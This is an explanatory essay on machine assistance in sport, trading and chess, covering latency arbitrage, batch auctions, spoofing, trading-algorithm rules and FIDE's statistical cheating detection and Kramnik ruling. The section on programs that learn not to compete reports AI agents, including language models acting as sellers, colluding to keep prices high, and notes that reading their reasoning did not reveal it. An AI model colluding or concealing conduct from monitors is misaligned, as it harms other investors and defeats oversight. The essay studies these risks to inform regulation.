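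Formula One faced a similar question about radio messages. Its rules require the driver to drive "alone and unaided", but engineers with far more data talk to the driver throughout the race. In 2016 officials tried to forbid most coaching and penalised Nico Rosberg at the British Grand Prix for taking advice about a gearbox fault. They dropped most of the restrictions later that month. Teams can now use computer models to choose when to change tyres and tell the driver what to do. This treats strategy as the team's work and driving as the driver's, which is reasonable in a sport that also awards a championship to teams.

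### Machines that help the umpire

A machine that helps a referee performs no part of the contest for either side. Major League Baseball introduced such a system for the 2026 season. Twelve cameras track each pitch, but a human umpire still calls it a ball or a strike. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call by tapping his cap or helmet. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

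The cameras would give competitors machine help if a coach could see the result before the player decided to challenge, so the league requires the player to challenge at once, without advice from the dugout. Knowing when the umpire is wrong has become a small skill, and players aren't especially good at it. They won about 52% of their challenges in the 2025 spring trial.

The league also had to define the strike zone more exactly for the machine. Umpires had judged its height from each batter's stance, but the machine sets the bottom at 27% of the batter's standing height and the top at 53.5%. Catchers practise catching borderline pitches so smoothly that the umpire calls them strikes, and batters can now challenge those calls. The skill still earns strikes when nobody challenges, but it would earn none if the machine called every pitch.

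## Trading and the regulation of machine conduct

Financial regulators let machines compete with people, and their rules mostly restrict how the machines behave. They can allow this because a stock market does not exist to find the best trader, and software can make trading cheaper and prices more accurate.

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a market in which computer programs bid at random, subject only to a ban on loss-making trades. The programs captured nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as people did. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, takes this as evidence that a market's rules matter more than its traders' sophistication.

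The results from real markets were more mixed. Aldridge cites research showing that trading programs narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices more informative. But in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, fast trading firms did not start the fall but made it worse.

### A ten-cent race

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell each share that nobody has yet accepted. A new order trades against the best price on the other side, and among offers at the same price, the earliest goes first. A market maker is a firm that keeps offers on both sides and earns the difference between its buying and selling prices, called the spread. Its offers allow other investors to trade at once, without waiting for someone who wants to make the opposite trade.

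Suppose a share is worth $20.01. A market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at $20.00 and to sell 1,000 at $20.02. News then raises the share's value to $20.11. The market maker sends a message withdrawing its offer to sell at $20.02, but other fast firms have seen the same news and send orders to buy at that price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and one of the buy orders arrives five microseconds (millionths of a second) before the withdrawal. The buyer pays $20.02 each for 1,000 shares worth $20.11 each and makes $90, which the market maker loses.

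In latency arbitrage, a trader profits by acting on public news a fraction of a second before others can change their prices, without knowing anything the market maker doesn't know.

A market maker can't protect itself just by matching its rivals' speed. If it competes with four equally fast firms, one of them will react first four times in five, so the market maker loses an average of $72 whenever such news arrives. It earns a cent per share from ordinary customers, so it needs to trade 7,200 shares with them to recover the loss. If it can't, it has to widen the spread, which raises trading costs even for investors who never joined the race.

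### Replacing the race with an auction

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim blamed the race on the way exchanges process orders. A firm that stays slow loses to faster rivals, but once every firm has paid for faster equipment, none of them is ahead. They estimated that one kind of latency arbitrage, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks it, was worth about $75 million a year. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), competition only raised the speed a firm needed to win such profits and did not remove them.

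Budish and his co-authors proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at the single price where supply meets demand. In the example, a five-microsecond lead would matter only if the news came in the last five microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 20,000. Even then, four firms wanting the same 1,000 shares would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $20.11, so the market maker would lose little by selling.

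However, auctions make everyone wait, and no new price can form until the next one. Aldridge notes that longer intervals leave prices out of date, while shorter ones bring back some of the race. In Haas and Zoican's model (*Discrete or continuous trading?*, 2016), fast firms' offers can still go stale if the auction closes before the firms have processed the news, and the spread sometimes widens. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (*Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, 2022) agree with Budish and his colleagues that auctions are better when nobody trades on private information, a condition that real markets never meet.

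### Counting races in London

Ordinary exchange data record trades and changes to the order book but leave out failed attempts, so researchers could see only who won a race. To identify the losers as well, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied every message between the London Stock Exchange and its traders on 43 days in autumn 2015. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain the 2.2 billion messages, which covered the FTSE 350, an index of the largest listed companies in Britain.

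The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to accept or withdraw the same offer, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The first two messages also had to arrive too close together for the second trader to have been reacting to the first. This window was typically about 180 microseconds, and the researchers capped it at 500.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
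| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Time races took up per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 0.043 seconds |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

The races were so close that in about 4% of them the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. In about a fifth of races, the winner made a loss, measured against the price one second later.

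Latency arbitrage cost a total of about 50p for every £10,000 traded outside races. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that eliminating it would reduce the amount investors pay to trade immediately by 17%. They estimated the annual sums at stake to be £60 million in Britain and about $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange, and it ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the time window used.

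The problem extends beyond public order books to dark pools, which are trading venues that hide their orders. These venues copy prices from another exchange, so a fast trader can profit by trading against an order there when the copied price is out of date. Markets Media's *Sharks in the Dark* (2023) summarises later research on these venues.

### Taiwan gives up auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the last large market to rely mainly on batch auctions. On 23 March 2020 it replaced its five-second auctions with continuous trading, which let researchers test the theory in reverse.

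Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 of Taiwan's largest companies with South Korean ones, partly to separate the effect of the move to continuous trading from that of the pandemic. As the theory predicts, market makers lost more to traders who picked off their offers. Trading costs rose in the busiest shares, but other savings offset the increase in less busy ones. Some measures of price accuracy improved and others worsened.

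The trading firm Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, came to the opposite conclusion. Its *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) credits the change with lower spreads and more stable prices, and The Trade reported the firm's claim that the change had saved investors $550 million in a year. Citadel makes money from continuous trading, so its figures deserve some suspicion. But Aldridge describes a 2026 study by the academics Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang that also found cheaper trading and more accurate prices, at least for small and medium-sized companies. The study found, however, that faster traders captured more of the gains and that individual investors lost more in the shares of smaller companies.

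The Korean comparison makes Indriawan and colleagues' result more convincing for the largest companies, but continuous trading may well have been an improvement for smaller ones. Neither result is a good test of the reform that Budish and his co-authors wanted, because Taiwan's auctions lasted fifty times as long as the tenth of a second they suggested. Overall market quality improved when Taiwan had earlier cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five, so the wait may cause much of the harm from auctions.

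No major exchange has since made frequent batch auctions its main way of trading. Several European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but ESMA found in 2019 that 99.9% of the orders in them took their price from elsewhere. According to Markets Media, trading firms objected that auctions on one exchange would fit badly with continuous trading on the others. Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep the present system. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, by Budish, Lee and Shim, presents a model in which exchanges compete away their profits on trading fees but earn money by selling faster connections, income they would lose if speed stopped mattering.

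### Equal cables and a deliberate delay

Traders can rent space for their servers in the same building as the exchange's computers. EU law lets exchanges sell this service but requires the terms to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. Exchanges commonly give every customer a cable of the same length. The rule stops an exchange from favouring one trading firm over another, but it doesn't help an investor who can't justify the rent.

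Firms with equal cables can still gain an advantage. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, complained that the derivatives exchange Eurex had let rivals start sending an order before they knew whether they wanted it, then corrupt the message nanoseconds later if new information made the order unattractive. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates* reported Mosaic's claim that this had cost market participants €75 million. Eurex denied the allegation, and a court blocked Mosaic's lawsuit on procedural grounds.

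From April 2026, Eurex nevertheless changed how it limits messages, and traders said this would end the technique, according to Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. The position is less settled in the United States. The exchange operator Cboe wrote a rule to clarify its ban, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, suspended the rule in March 2026 after a trading firms' group intervened, Global Trading reported.

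The American exchange IEX instead slows orders down, passing them through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. A delay alone would not help the market maker in the ten-cent race, because its withdrawal would arrive late too. IEX therefore reprices offers itself during the delay. When its software detects that prices are moving on other exchanges, it can update a customer's offer before the delayed orders arrive.

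IEX already uses this system for shares, and the SEC approved it for options in September 2025. Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court, arguing among other things that the delay discriminated unfairly between traders. The judges rejected all of its arguments on 29 May 2026 (InvestmentNews, *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump*, 2026). In their opinion, which appears at the start of Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), the judges put investors' losses to latency arbitrage at more than $5 billion a year. The range in the London study is too wide to support so firm a figure. In October the clearing house OCC (2026) announced that it would settle trades for the new options exchange.

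### Testing, switching off and spoofing

EU law also regulates the program itself. Since 2018, firms have had to test a trading algorithm before using it, block orders of an abnormal size or price, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once using a "kill switch". After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls. As a result, ESMA (2026) published a supervisory briefing in February, which also covers AI. Deloitte describes the briefing as non-binding but highly consequential, because national regulators will use it when they inspect firms.

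Human involvement does not exempt a firm from the rules on algorithmic trading. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA counts it as algorithmic trading if a trader decides to buy 10,000 shares and lets software choose when to send each order. Software that only chooses which exchange to use does not count. A firm that uses an AI model to choose the price or timing of orders therefore has the same duties as one that uses a simple script.

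Spoofing means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose a trader wants to buy the $20.01 share cheaply and offers 50,000 shares for sale at $20.03. The large order suggests that the price is about to fall, so other programs lower their offers from $20.02 to $20.00. The trader buys 1,000 shares, saving $20, and cancels the large order. A program can repeat this all day. American law has banned spoofing by name in futures markets since 2010, and EU law treats it as market manipulation.

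Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, as the one in the ten-cent race tried to do, so prosecutors have to show what the trader intended when placing the order. In 2015 they won the first criminal conviction under the American ban, against the futures trader Michael Coscia, partly because the programmer he had hired testified that the large orders were meant as a decoy. Such direct evidence is not always necessary, since *Tribunal upholds spoofing decision despite no 'smoking gun'* reports a finding that was upheld without it. A program that discovered the trick by trial and error would be a harder case, because nobody may have told it to do so.

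### India's rules for home-made algorithms

European rules on algorithms mainly concern professional firms, but India's markets regulator, SEBI, has written rules for ordinary investors who automate their trades. It issued them in February 2025 and postponed them more than once after brokers and software vendors asked for more time. They took full effect on 1 April 2026.

Under the rules of India's National Stock Exchange, every order that a customer's software sends through a broker's programming interface counts as algorithmic and must carry an identifying tag (NSE, 2025). Orders may come only from a registered internet address, and the customer must log in again every trading day, according to FYERS's *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading*. Customers who send no more than ten orders a second need not register their strategy with the exchange. They may share a program they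 wrote only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, according to Tradejini's *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You*.

The broker Zerodha welcomed the rules because they recognised a practice whose legal status had been unclear. The threshold is based on the assumption that most ordinary investors automate for convenience and aren't trying to trade faster than others, which seems right. The tag lets an exchange trace a faulty program without forcing its owner to explain how it works. The family rule is presumably meant to stop people from selling untested strategies to strangers, but it is harder to enforce because a copied script looks like any other.

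### Programs that learn not to compete

A firm can test its own algorithm thoroughly and still miss what happens when several algorithms trade in the same market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs used reinforcement learning, meaning they tried different actions and repeated the profitable ones. They ended up making more profit than traders competing with one another would, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

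Suppose a share trades at $20.01 and two such programs have data showing it is worth $20.11. If they compete, each buys quickly to get ahead of the other, and the price soon reaches $20.11. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and both make more money. But either program could make still more by speeding up while the other buys slowly, so the slow buying lasts only if something prevents this.

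Dou and colleagues identified two ways this can happen. In the first, the programs learn to track the price and to trade aggressively for a while if it moves more than expected, which makes cheating on the arrangement unprofitable. In the second, which requires no such strategy, a program that happens to lose money on an aggressive trade may stop making such trades, even if they would be profitable on average. If all the programs share this flaw, they all trade too cautiously.

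Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, so "collusion" without agreement, communication or intent is a contradiction. He has a point about the word, which matters legally because competition law usually requires an agreement. But other investors get the same misleading price whatever the behaviour is called. The more serious doubt is whether simulated programs behave like real ones, which face more rivals and changing conditions.

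Language models raise the same concern. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews experiments in which models acting as sellers kept prices above the competitive level. They colluded much more when they could message one another, and less under regulatory oversight. Reading a model's written reasoning was not enough to detect collusion, because in one experiment the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its behaviour still kept prices too high. Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets too, and some of it from GPT-4, which is now very old. According to the survey, no single firm's records can reveal collusion, which is a problem for European rules that rely heavily on each firm's tests. An exchange or regulator that sees everyone's orders would have a better chance of detecting it.

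Regulators have so far mostly fitted AI into existing rules. ESMA's briefing links the duties on algorithms to the EU's AI Act, according to RegAlert (2026). In the United States, the SEC withdrew fourteen proposed rules in June 2025. One would have exposed many small investors' orders to competition in auctions. Another would have addressed conflicts of interest when brokers use AI and similar tools to steer customers.

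### Whether bought speed is unfair

The writer Michael Lewis called the stock market "rigged" in his 2014 book *Flash Boys*. Bill Harts, a lobbyist for fast trading firms, replied that widespread latency arbitrage was a "myth". Aquilina and colleagues think their figures support parts of both views. Latency arbitrage costs about 50p on a £10,000 trade, which a household saving for retirement need not worry about. But a fund that trades £1 billion a year pays about £50,000, and a handful of firms collect much of the money.

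Ordinary investors pay far less to trade than they did when people shouted orders across a floor, as defenders of fast trading point out. Most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. It came mainly from automation, which batch auctions would keep. It is therefore more useful to compare today's markets with equally automated ones in which firms don't race to be fastest than with the old trading floors.

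A better defence is that speed protects market makers, because a firm that can withdraw its outdated offers in time loses less and can afford a narrower spread. But this defence fits some fast firms much better than others. In the London races, the top six firms did about 80% of the trading against other people's offers and supplied only about 42% of the offers that traders accepted. Much of the profit therefore came at the expense of slower firms, including slower market makers.

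Nobody thinks it unfair that a rich fund employs more analysts, and an analyst may discover something that makes the price more accurate. In the ten-cent race, by contrast, the share reaches $20.11 whether the market maker or the sniper acts first, and nobody outside the race can use the few microseconds between them. Equal access to server space doesn't answer this objection, because if more firms could afford to join, they would spend more on the race and the price would still reflect the news at practically the same time.

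The race is therefore easier to criticize as waste than as cheating, because the winners follow the rules and each small investor loses very little. This gives regulators a reason to change how exchanges process orders, but little reason to punish the traders. Before requiring auctions everywhere, regulators could try holding them every tenth of a second in a few heavily traded shares, where the London and Taiwan studies suggest the race does the most harm.

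## Chess and the proof of hidden help

Britain's financial regulator could identify the losers of trading races because it had every message that firms sent to the exchange. A chess arbiter has much less evidence. When an accomplice signals a move, the only record is the game itself, which shows a good move that the player might have found without help.

FIDE, the international chess federation, now relies partly on statistics to detect cheating. It also punishes people who make accusations without good grounds, because innocent players have almost no way to prove that they played without help.

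### What FIDE forbids

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) define cheating as deliberately using an electronic device or any other source of information or advice during a game. Notes, books, coaches and spectators all count as sources, so taking a friend's whispered advice breaks the same rule as using an engine on a phone. Even a failed attempt counts as cheating.

Carrying a phone is a separate offence, and the player normally loses the game, whatever they meant to do with it. The regulations treat carrying smart glasses, watches and even some pens and wallets, or refusing a search or scan, the same way. Officials can punish all of these without showing that the player consulted anything, but to convict someone of cheating they must show deliberate use.

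Hidden help is much easier to prove when a device is found. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) cites the six-year ban of the grandmaster Igor Rausis, which needed no statistical model because his phone was found in a toilet during a tournament in 2019.

### From a suspicion to a ruling

Suppose Clara, at a strong international tournament, suspects her opponent Leo of getting help. Staff may already have scanned both players at the door and run their games through a statistical screen. Clara can tell an arbiter privately, and the rules protect her if she does. The arbiter can then watch Leo more closely. If she wants to make a formal complaint, she must submit it in writing, with her reasons, to the chief fair play officer or the chief arbiter, who must warn her that a manifestly unfounded complaint carries a penalty.

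If Clara's complaint rests only on an unsupported assumption that Leo is playing better than his rating suggests, FIDE treats it as manifestly unfounded. If she complains after the tournament, she also has to explain why she didn't complain earlier.

The officer investigates on the spot and sends a report to FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which can appoint a panel of up to three members. The panel considers physical evidence, witness accounts and the statistics, and may ask a grandmaster for an opinion on the moves. Unless it unanimously dismisses the case, the panel must notify Leo in writing and let him respond. Everyone involved must keep the complaint confidential until the investigation ends.

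If the panel thinks Leo cheated, it proposes a sanction, and the Fair Play Commission votes on whether to send the case to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission for judgment. That commission is a separate body, so the investigators don't rule on their own case. Leo can appeal within FIDE and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which also heard the disputes over Pistorius's and Leeper's running blades. FIDE can pursue a case for up to five years after an event, or one year if the event was online.

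Most tournaments are smaller than this one, and the national federation usually handles their complaints. A national ban applies only in that country unless FIDE adopts it. FIDE's online authority covers its own official events, and it may monitor private ones that offer prize money or attract top players, but sites such as Chess.com mostly police themselves.

### Turning moves into a z-score

FIDE has approved one statistical method so far, developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who is also an international master. An engine evaluates the positions a player faced, and Regan's model estimates how likely someone with the player's rating was to choose each available move. Three tests then compare these estimates with the moves the player made.

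| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Move-matching | How often the player chose the engine's favourite move |
| Equal-top value | How often the player's move was as good as the favourite, by the engine's evaluation |
| Average scaled difference | How much the player's moves gave away on average, adjusted for the state of the game |

The tests partly make up for one another's weaknesses. If two moves are equally good and the player picks the one the engine listed second, move-matching counts a miss, but equal-top value doesn't. Neither distinguishes a slightly inferior move from a blunder, but average scaled difference does.

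Each test produces a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the player's result and the expected one. In the move-matching test, if *p* is the chance of a match on a given move, the expected number of matches is the sum of all the *p*'s, and the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*). An obvious recapture with a *p* of 0.98 therefore gives officials almost no evidence, because nearly everyone would play it.

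Suppose Leo plays 200 moves in five games and has an even chance of matching the engine on each one. The model's expected total is 100 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. He would need 118 matches to pass a z-score of 2.50, 131 to pass 4.25 and 136 to pass 5.00. In practice, the chances differ from move to move, and FIDE combines all three tests into one overall score.

FIDE uses those three thresholds for different purposes. The figures in the last column come from applying the normal distribution, or bell curve, to a million honest players, each tested once.

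| Threshold | Use | Honest results above it | False flags among a million honest players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | Support for other evidence | 1 in 161 | About 6,200 |
| 4.25 | Online games, with no other evidence | 1 in 94,000 | About 11 |
| 5.00 | Over-the-board games, with no other evidence | 1 in 3.5 million | Most likely none |

A score above 4.25 online, or 5.00 over the board, creates a presumption of cheating. If the Fair Play Commission then brings a case, the player has to rebut the presumption. Leo might show that he had memorised a long sequence of moves at home, which is allowed. But if he just played better that week than he ever had, it is hard to see what evidence he could offer.

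These thresholds took effect in November 2024. FIDE's ethics commission still cited that version of the regulations in July 2026, in *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*, its ruling against the former world champion.

### How many flagged players cheated

An honest player has a 1 in 94,000 chance of scoring above 4.25. The chance that a player who scored above 4.25 is honest is different, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all players who cheat. The same applies to the chance that a text flagged by an AI-text detector was written by a human, which depends on the share of texts that are AI-written.

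Let *b* be the base rate of cheating, *d* the share of cheats who exceed the threshold and *f* the share of honest players who do. The chance that a flagged player cheated is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Suppose 1% of a million players cheat, and half of all cheats exceed 4.25 and 90% exceed 2.50.

| | Above 4.25 | Above 2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged, out of 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest players flagged, out of 990,000 | About 11 | About 6,100 |
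| Chance that a flagged player cheated | 99.8% | 59% |

At a score of 4.25, the odds are about 470 to 1 that a flagged player cheated. At 2.50, about four in ten flagged players are innocent, so FIDE doesn't let that score decide a case by itself.

FIDE gives higher odds, about 1,000 to 1, that a player who exceeds its online threshold has cheated. That figure would be right if about 2% of players cheated and half of them exceeded the threshold, or if 1% cheated and nearly all of them exceeded it. FIDE regards 99% to 99.9% confidence as enough for "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof that CAS uses, so odds of 470 to 1 would also be enough.

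FIDE says that the threshold of 5.00 for over-the-board play is similarly placed. If it flags half of the cheats, the odds that a flagged player cheated reach 1,000 to 1 when only about one player in 1,700 cheats. The higher threshold makes sense if cheating is that much rarer in person, where players have to get a device past the staff and use it unnoticed.

The rarity of cheating also limits what a score of 2.50 can add. Suppose one over-the-board player in 2,000 cheats and Leo scores just above 2.50. The chance that he cheated is about 7%. An arbiter then notices him leaving the hall before each difficult move. Suppose half of cheats do this, but only one honest player in a hundred does. If this behaviour is unrelated to the score, the chance that he cheated rises to 78%. That would justify a search, but it is well short of FIDE's standard for a conviction.

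These calculations assume that the model is right about how much honest play varies. If real results varied by 10% more than the model expects, an apparent score of 4.25 would really be about 3.86, and a million honest players would produce about 56 false flags instead of 11. Ratings can also be out of date. A twelve-year-old who has improved quickly since her last rated tournament will outplay the predictions for her old rating without any help. Officials also test people more than once. If they tested each of the million players after each of ten tournaments, they would expect more than 100 false flags at 4.25.

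The base rate is the least certain number, because nobody can count the cheats who are never caught. According to Keren, Chess.com has about 200 million members and closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules, including those of a few grandmasters. That is 0.05% of the membership each month. This percentage is not a reliable base rate for any particular event, because many members hardly ever play and one cheat can open several accounts. It is even less reliable for Titled Tuesday, the site's weekly tournament for players with official titles, where the entrants are much stronger and play for money.

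### What one move is worth

Regan's tests work best against players who copy an engine move after move. Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, measured how much a player could gain from far less help.

He had the engine Stockfish play against itself with both sides weakened to a rating of 1500, roughly that of a club player. A full-strength copy monitored the game and could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each average score came from a million games.

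| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| Five moves chosen at random | 0.585 |
| One well-chosen move | 0.705 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.822 |

By the standard rating formula, one well-chosen move per game was worth about 140 rating points, and two were worth about 255. A few moves decide the result of a chess game, but most matter little because the player would have found a decent one without help.

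People may gain more or less than this. A weakened Stockfish makes some random errors, unlike a person's, and a human player might not understand an engine's move well enough to follow it up. Grandmasters blunder less often than players rated 1500, so one move would have less to correct, but they are much better at winning once they have an advantage.

Help this sparse may not show up in an average. In the example of Leo's 200 moves, one extra match in each of his five games would raise the total from 100 to 105 and his z-score by only 0.7. Honest players often do that well by luck. Luck tends to even out over more games, which would make a steady surplus easier for officials to detect, but a tournament may have only nine.

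### The order of the moves

Turk and Polson (2026) argue in *Chess Signatures of Play* that averages also don't show when a player was accurate. Honest players usually play worse as positions get harder. A player who gets help with hard positions may instead become more accurate in them, and can still have the same average as an honest player.

The test treats a game as a path on a graph, with the difficulty of the position, *c*, on one axis and the quality of the move, *q*, on the other. It measures a signed area called the Lévy area, ½∫(*c* d*q* − *q* d*c*). If difficulty rises from 0 to 1 and quality rises from 0 to 1 afterwards, the path turns a corner and the area is ½. If they rise together, the path is a straight line and the area is zero. If quality rises first, the area is −½. The area therefore shows whether changes in quality tend to follow changes in difficulty, which an average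 cannot show.

Turk and Polson also deal with repeated testing. If officials check a player after each of nine rounds, and an honest player has a 0.6% chance of failing each check, the chance of at least one false flag could be as high as 5.4%. In their alternative, officials start with an imaginary dollar and bet it against the player's honesty, move by move, at odds that would be fair if the player were honest. However they bet, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $1,000 against an honest player is at most 1 in 1,000, so they can check the total as often as they like and stop whenever they want.

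In simulations, the test kept false accusations at the intended rate and caught 98% of blatant cheats. It did not flag play as accurate as Magnus Carlsen's, and it caught some simulated cheats whose averages, including the number of engine matches, were identical to an honest player's. But it caught almost none of the subtle cheats, so it doesn't yet solve the problem that Keren's results raise.

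The simulations may also overstate how well the method works. In Turk and Polson's model, a cheat's accuracy improves one move after the position becomes difficult. Real help would presumably improve the difficult move itself, and it is unclear how much of the signal would remain in that case. FIDE could not reasonably base a ban on the test until it had been tried on real games by players known to have cheated.

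### Carlsen and Niemann

Because the evidence is often inconclusive, strong players can suspect each other for years. In September 2022 Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at a tournament in St Louis and withdrew the next day. He later said publicly that he believed Niemann had cheated more than he had admitted. Niemann acknowledged cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating over the board. Chess.com concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but that is poor evidence of whether he cheated in a game played in person in front of arbiters.

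Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled two months later. FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. An accuser can therefore have reasonable grounds for suspicion even when an investigation finds no cheating.

### Kramnik's statistics

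Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, has been on both sides of such disputes. During his title match in 2006, his opponent's manager complained about how often he went to the toilet. Since late 2023 he has raised suspicions himself, mostly about Titled Tuesday, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays".

In a November 2025 complaint to the ethics commission, FIDE's management board described two years of posts in which Kramnik named players next to his own statistics and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. In May 2024, he listed twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays" and added, "Enjoy." He returned repeatedly to Daniel Naroditsky, a popular American grandmaster and teacher, asking in public whether Chess.com had let him use an engine. On 20 October 2025, he also suggested that Naroditsky was taking drugs. News of Naroditsky's death, at 29, came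 out the same day.

Friends of Naroditsky told FIDE that the allegations had left him anxious and obsessed with proving his innocence. The Czech grandmaster David Navara, who was also involved, reported panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a 68-point drop in his rating. The Fair Play Commission, which added its own complaint in December, mentioned Naroditsky's death as context but did not claim that Kramnik had caused it. It also accused Kramnik of targeting children as young as ten.

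The Fair Play Commission asked Regan and two other experts, David Smerdon and Jeff Sonas, to examine Kramnik's claims, many of which concerned long runs of good results. All three experts agreed that the winning streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster whom Kramnik had also singled out, were consistent with normal play. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

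Long streaks are less surprising than they look. A player who wins 85% of his games has only about a 4% chance of winning the next twenty. But over 2,000 games, he should have about a dozen runs of twenty or more wins, so anyone who looks for a streak will find one. Likewise, if someone published the name of every player above 2.50 in the base-rate example, about 6,100 of the 15,100 people named would be innocent.

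Kramnik denied accusing anyone. He said that his statistics were preliminary findings and that his posts were requests for an investigation, which neither FIDE nor Chess.com ever carried out, although he had offered to cooperate. He called "Cheating Tuesdays" a joke about a general problem and said he was not responsible for how strangers on social media interpreted accurate figures. He pointed out that Fabiano Caruana, another elite player, had also complained about cheating in the event. He said that the experts had misunderstood his method, which looked for "overperforming streaks" rather than winning streaks, and that Regan was biased against him.

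Kramnik also gave his own account of his dealings with Naroditsky and Navara, whom he was said to have harmed. He said that Naroditsky had repeatedly insulted him, had admitted running an engine during a series of online games and had never explained how it followed his moves from another monitor. He said that the remark about drugs came from concern for Naroditsky's health, and he denied any responsibility for his death. He also said that he had never accused Navara of cheating and had promptly corrected a misunderstanding about one post. Meanwhile, he was suing Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom for defamation in Geneva.

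### The ruling and the appeal

A chamber of three ruled on 3 July 2026. It found Kramnik guilty on eight charges and not guilty on three.

| Charge | Decision |
|---|---|
| Cyberbullying; failing to be a role model | Guilty, unanimously |
| Disrespecting others' dignity; harassment; psychological abuse | Guilty, 2 to 1 |
| Unjustified accusations; reckless accusations of cheating | Guilty, 2 to 1 |
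| Failing to cooperate with the investigation | Guilty, 2 to 1 |
| Breaching duties of integrity and of accountability; harming reputations | Not guilty, 2 to 1 |

The chamber did not decide whether any of the players had cheated. It also did not accept that the experts had proved Kramnik's method unreliable, because they had seen only the fragments he disclosed. The majority thought this did not help him, because an accusation is unjustified if the accuser lacked good grounds at the time, even if it later turns out to be true. Kramnik had relied on a method that nobody had validated. The majority also found that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results amounted to accusing them, whether or not he used the word.

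Khaled Arfa, who chaired the chamber, dissented on five of the guilty findings. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an allegation of cheating, and compared the case to Carlsen's withdrawal, which had also set off speculation without an explicit accusation. He added that the experts could not refute a method they had not seen, and that other leading players shared Kramnik's concerns.

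The majority's argument about the method is stronger. If an accuser could keep his calculations private and then say that nobody had disproved them, no accusation would ever count as reckless. Other players' concerns about Titled Tuesday also do little to justify suspicion of a particular person. As the chamber observed, the people who run established detection systems don't publish individual results by name.

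The majority is less convincing when it faults Kramnik for not using FIDE's confidential complaint procedure instead. Most of his suspicions concerned Chess.com's Titled Tuesday tournament. Under FIDE's rules, the federation only "may monitor" such private events. FIDE claims wide authority to punish accusations about online games but much less responsibility for investigating the games. A player with a sound suspicion about Titled Tuesday has to trust Chess.com to look into it, and may never learn what it found.

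The chamber was also strict about FIDE's own evidence. The management board had supported its complaint mainly with links to posts, and the chamber disregarded any that nobody had reliably copied into the file, because posts can be edited or deleted before an appeal. It acquitted Kramnik of harming players' reputations partly because none of them had filed a complaint themselves, although Navara had submitted 38 documents as a witness.

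The Fair Play Commission asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The chamber decided that the rules did not allow both penalties for the same breach. It banned Kramnik for two years from FIDE competitions and from working as an arbiter, organiser, coach or federation representative. It suspended the second year, so he serves it only if he commits another breach during a three-year probation. He must also do twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community.

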